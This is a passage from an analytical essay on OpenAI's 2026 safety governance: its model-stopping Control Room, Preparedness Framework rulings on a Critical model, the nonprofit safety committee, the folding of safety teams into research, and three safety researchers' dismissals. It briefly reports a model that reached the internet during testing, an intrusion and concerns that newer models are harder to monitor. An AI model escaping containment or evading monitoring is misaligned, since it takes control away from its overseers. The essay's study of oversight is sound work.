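OpenAI also built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a model from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the systems that run all the models, so individual research projects don't have to build their own way to stop them. In Khan's terms, the leaders removed a level at which a lower faction could block or delay their decision. This is probably the clearest improvement in any of the companies' ability to enforce decisions, though it can stop a run only after someone decides to give the order.

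OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research to the new secure systems before other work, so those researchers could resume while many others waited. In 2023 and 2024 the Superalignment team had struggled to get the chips OpenAI had promised it.

### Who made the decisions

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive or his delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and research and product staff can cite this rule when they ask for something milder than a pause.

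The rule for Critical models looks stricter. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards suitable for that level. The April 2025 version contains no such standards. OpenAI expected to add them before any model became Critical, and in August 2026 it announced that it was revising the framework. It then rated Astra Critical before publishing a new version.

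Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the company was therefore improvising its safeguards. OpenAI replies in effect that it delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened the protections and tested them before going ahead. Its position is reasonable if the detailed requirements it set in August count as the missing standards. But the same leadership set those requirements, judged whether Astra met them and stood to gain from releasing it. Read strictly, the rule also required OpenAI to halt all further development, but the company continued some smaller-scale work.

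OpenAI hasn't said publicly who made any of these decisions. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted this about the August slowdown, and OpenAI's later statements about September don't name anyone either. Under the written rules, Sam Altman or his delegate must have made or accepted each decision unless the board stepped in. In November the company wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review such determinations.

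The safety staff may have asked for the pauses and won, Altman may have ordered them himself, or the directors may have demanded some of them. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) cites a White House official who said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, which makes a government order in August unlikely. No account describes a research or product executive who objected. The pauses show that OpenAI's leaders could stop valuable work, but not whose objections, if any, they had to overcome.

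### A committee that can halt a release

The board's safety committee has more power than the framework suggests, because of agreements OpenAI made with California and Delaware. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The two states' attorneys general, who supervise charities there, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

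The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the main requirements for safety decisions at OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release, even when the model satisfies the company's own rules. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

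Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested the delay of two models and had delayed others by asking for more data before its final review. He said it had met no pushback. His testimony is the best available evidence that anyone other than OpenAI's managers can postpone a release, though he didn't name the models or say how long they were delayed. He also testified before all the decisions of the summer, so his testimony can't show that the committee was behind them.

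The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's managers for information, much as the directors did before they dismissed Altman in 2023. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation, although the nonprofit has the right to halt the corporation's products.

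### Two boards with mostly the same members

The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board. Any decision by the nonprofit to overrule the corporation would therefore be made mostly by the corporation's own directors.

This matters less for safety than for commercial questions, since the agreements require the nine to put the mission first on both boards. They could still avoid the requirement by treating a question as commercial. For example, a decision to give the research unit chips that the safety team wanted could be classed as a safety question or a budget question. OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a safety and security issue.

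Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026. He and Kolter are the only two directors who don't also serve on the corporation's board. His appointment fulfilled a commitment due by late October. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses it as the minimum the agreements required and a possible response to bad publicity. It could still make a considerable difference, because someone with his background can tell when a safety report leaves out an important test, which few of the other directors could do. But he and Kolter can't outvote the other nine, and the published material doesn't show what part, if any, either man played in the September pause.

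Investors have more formal power under the new structure than in 2023, when they had no vote on OpenAI's directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds vote of the corporation's shareholders can now remove its directors. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove at most a third of the directors in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26 per cent of the shares after the restructuring. If every share carried one vote and the nonprofit opposed a removal, it would take about 90 per cent of the remaining votes (66.7 ÷ 74). The other shareholders couldn't choose the replacements, and they can't vote to remove Kolter or Christiano.

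The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and the nonprofit will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that these financial interests could make the committee favour speed. The incentive is weak for any individual director, since the money would go to the charity. But a director who cares about the charity's medical research or its work on AI risks could sincerely believe that a faster, richer OpenAI would do more good.

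The attorneys general can also take the nonprofit's directors to court if they neglect their duties. A safety researcher with an objection might therefore be able to bypass the chief executive by persuading the committee, or by persuading a state that the committee isn't doing its job. To do either, the researcher needs to be able to talk to the directors, and perhaps to outsiders.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

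In July, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* notes that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader. OpenAI had already closed its Mission Alignment team in February, after 16 months.

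The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested models for dangerous capabilities. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over its work, and different people became responsible for biological risks and for hacking. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

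An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August that the company had not disbanded the team and that it had strong research leaders for each of the main risks. All of them report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its story.

Despite the denial, neither side disputes that OpenAI has divided the risks among several senior people. They disagree about whether those people still make up a team, which depends partly on what counts as a team. It would be more useful to know whether someone below Jain still compiles a full account of a model's dangers, and whether that person has staff and chips that the research unit can't take away, but OpenAI hasn't said.

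### Separate or embedded

There is a good case for embedding safety staff in research. People who work alongside a model's developers can learn about a problem months before launch, when it is still easy to fix. Chen wrote that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. With a separate team, people can also file warnings and then forget about them. According to The Next Web, many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for these reasons and considered it an improvement.

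The argument for a separate safety team is that its members can object to a project without needing permission from the person running it. Critics of the July merger argue that safety staff inside research have less leverage to delay a product. When one named team is responsible for declaring a model dangerous, regulators and journalists also know whom to ask about it.

The choice between a separate safety team and one embedded with developers depends on how many problems each team notices and how many of its warnings reach someone who can act on them. Suppose a separate team notices half of all serious problems and gets 90 per cent of its warnings to the chief executive, who then hears about 45 per cent of the problems. An embedded team that notices 80 per cent does better only if more than about 56 per cent of its warnings get past the head of research. Working closely with developers therefore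 helps little if the head of research can settle a dispute before anyone more senior hears of it.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that American banks with stronger and more independent risk managers had lower risk, which gives some support to separation. But safety researchers probably lose more than risk managers do by working at a distance. The researchers may need to watch a model being trained, whereas risk managers can learn most of what they need from a bank's accounts.

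OpenAI slowed Astra in August, after the reorganisation, so embedding safety staff did not prevent its leaders from limiting a model. But the results were alarming and the company was already under scrutiny. OpenAI's experience since July therefore doesn't settle whether an embedded team could get a model limited in a harder case, where its evidence was ambiguous and Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety, wanted to continue.

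### Three dismissals

Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July intrusion. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of AI companies used the term in an open letter in July.

OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in the week of 28 September, around the time its training pause ended. The researchers then published a letter to the company's directors and safety advisers. OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. Financial Express published the reply in full.

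Each researcher gave a different account of the reasons:

- **Wang** says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department didn't act. She later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.
- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that studied the intrusion with OpenAI's permission. He says a manager told him orally that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, without giving details.
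- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property.

Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" (meaning the stated reasons hid the real ones), according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report published by KJZZ. The three also denied telling the news outlet The Information that OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

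The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has released no record of its investigation and says it normally keeps such matters private. The researchers have a reason to present their conduct favourably, but some of their claims are specific enough for the company to check. For example, if Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, the department should have a record of the request.

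The important question about Korbak and Balesni's dismissals is whether the rules were clear. A company has to be able to stop employees from giving away its secrets, and if both men knowingly broke an established policy, their dismissals were not "pretextual". In their letter, the researchers argued that OpenAI was making up its procedures during an unprecedented investigation and that they had followed its existing norms. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and had support from directors and executives. If so, OpenAI punished him for something that senior people had encouraged.

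The dismissals could make safety staff less independent even if OpenAI was right about all three. Employees who don't know which contacts are allowed will probably avoid some that are. The dismissed researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Their evidence is indirect and they are not neutral, but the concern is plausible because the dismissals involved the kind of contact with outsiders that safety staff need to investigate incidents.

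This also affects what the directors learn from employees. In 2023 OpenAI's board learned about Altman's conduct largely from executives who worked for him. Balesni's contact with directors in 2026 could have informed them about models in a similar way. Other employees may now be less willing to give directors such information.

### What they asked for and what they got

The researchers made three recommendations in their letter, and an unnamed research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with them.

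| Recommendation | OpenAI's answer in October | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise to work with outside assessors | It was finalising contracts and would give details within weeks | It signed agreements with four assessors in November |
| Preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models | It agreed, and said the whole industry had to commit to this, itself included | It proposed that developers prove they can monitor a model before making more capable ones |
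| Support open dialogue between its own safety researchers and outside ones | It said it encouraged debate and that many of its researchers already worked with outsiders | Under at least one agreement, assessors must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |

Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but it didn't. METR is one of the four assessors and will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro.

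The assessors have less access than Altman had promised. On 12 September he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators employee-level access. thezvi welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fell short of that pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

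OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. That may be enough when an assessor knows whom to ask for, but it helps much less when an employee has noticed something alarming and doesn't want the company to know who raised it.

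The three researchers had little leverage by then because they had already lost their jobs and could mainly embarrass the company. In 2023, by contrast, more than 700 employees could threaten to leave with Altman. The three may have sped up OpenAI's agreements with assessors, but the company had promised those before it dismissed anyone, and it conceded nothing on the dismissals.

### Why OpenAI limited its own units

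The timing suggests that safety incidents and test results prompted these decisions. OpenAI paused training soon after the July intrusion, slowed Astra the day after its staff reached a worrying conclusion, and stopped its most capable models after one of them reached the internet. Its leaders also had direct evidence that their safeguards were weaker than they had thought. The simplest explanation is that they became more worried about their models.

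Publicity probably strengthened the leaders' reaction. On 27 June, before outsiders knew of any problem, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a security test but advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After a server crashed in July, the company repaired it and resumed testing within days. In September a model gained only limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped work for 11 days. The leaders may have learned from July that small warnings can precede serious harm, but they also knew the public would judge another failure much more harshly.

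OpenAI also faced growing legal risk. California announced an investigation of the intrusion in early September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI on 14 October. In November California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The pauses didn't prevent the lawsuit, but they may help OpenAI defend itself.

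Most of these actions came after the August pauses, so they can explain the pauses only if OpenAI's lawyers expected them. The law also did not clearly require OpenAI to stop. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators in May, it described the older *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain complains that the newer document omits some of these practices, including the duty to halt development of Critical models. OpenAI therefore slowed Astra under a rule that it could probably have relaxed without breaking California's AI safety law. The attorneys general might still have argued that relaxing the rule violated the 2025 agreements.

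The planned stock-market listing, for which OpenAI had filed confidentially by July, is harder to interpret. A company about to sell shares has good reason to avoid another scandal, but also to avoid delays and show rapid growth. The listing fits better with the reorganisation of the safety teams, which OpenAI described as streamlining, because prospective investors may like a simpler company. They would also have found it hard to object to a few weeks' pause after such a serious incident.

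Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI fairly little because it already had the original Astra to sell. A cheaper model such as GPT-6.1 Sol could have reduced the loss further if it met most customers' needs, but there is no good public evidence that it influenced the decision. To judge whether it did, we would need to know when such a model became available and how many customers would have paid more for GPT-6.1 Astra.

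OpenAI's leaders were still willing to release a model rated Critical when they could restrict who used it. On 5 November the company gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which its makers have begun to fix. The leaders seem to have held back GPT-6.1 Astra because they weren't satisfied with its safety, rather than because they had ruled out selling models that powerful.

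Fear of competitors didn't stop these pauses, but it may affect later ones. By early December OpenAI was calling on other leading developers to agree on limits and to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. It wanted to keep careful companies from falling behind commercially, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI gave its own September pause as an example, saying it had lost ground to competitors as a result. If its leaders believe that, a research unit that opposes the next pause can quote them to argue against it.
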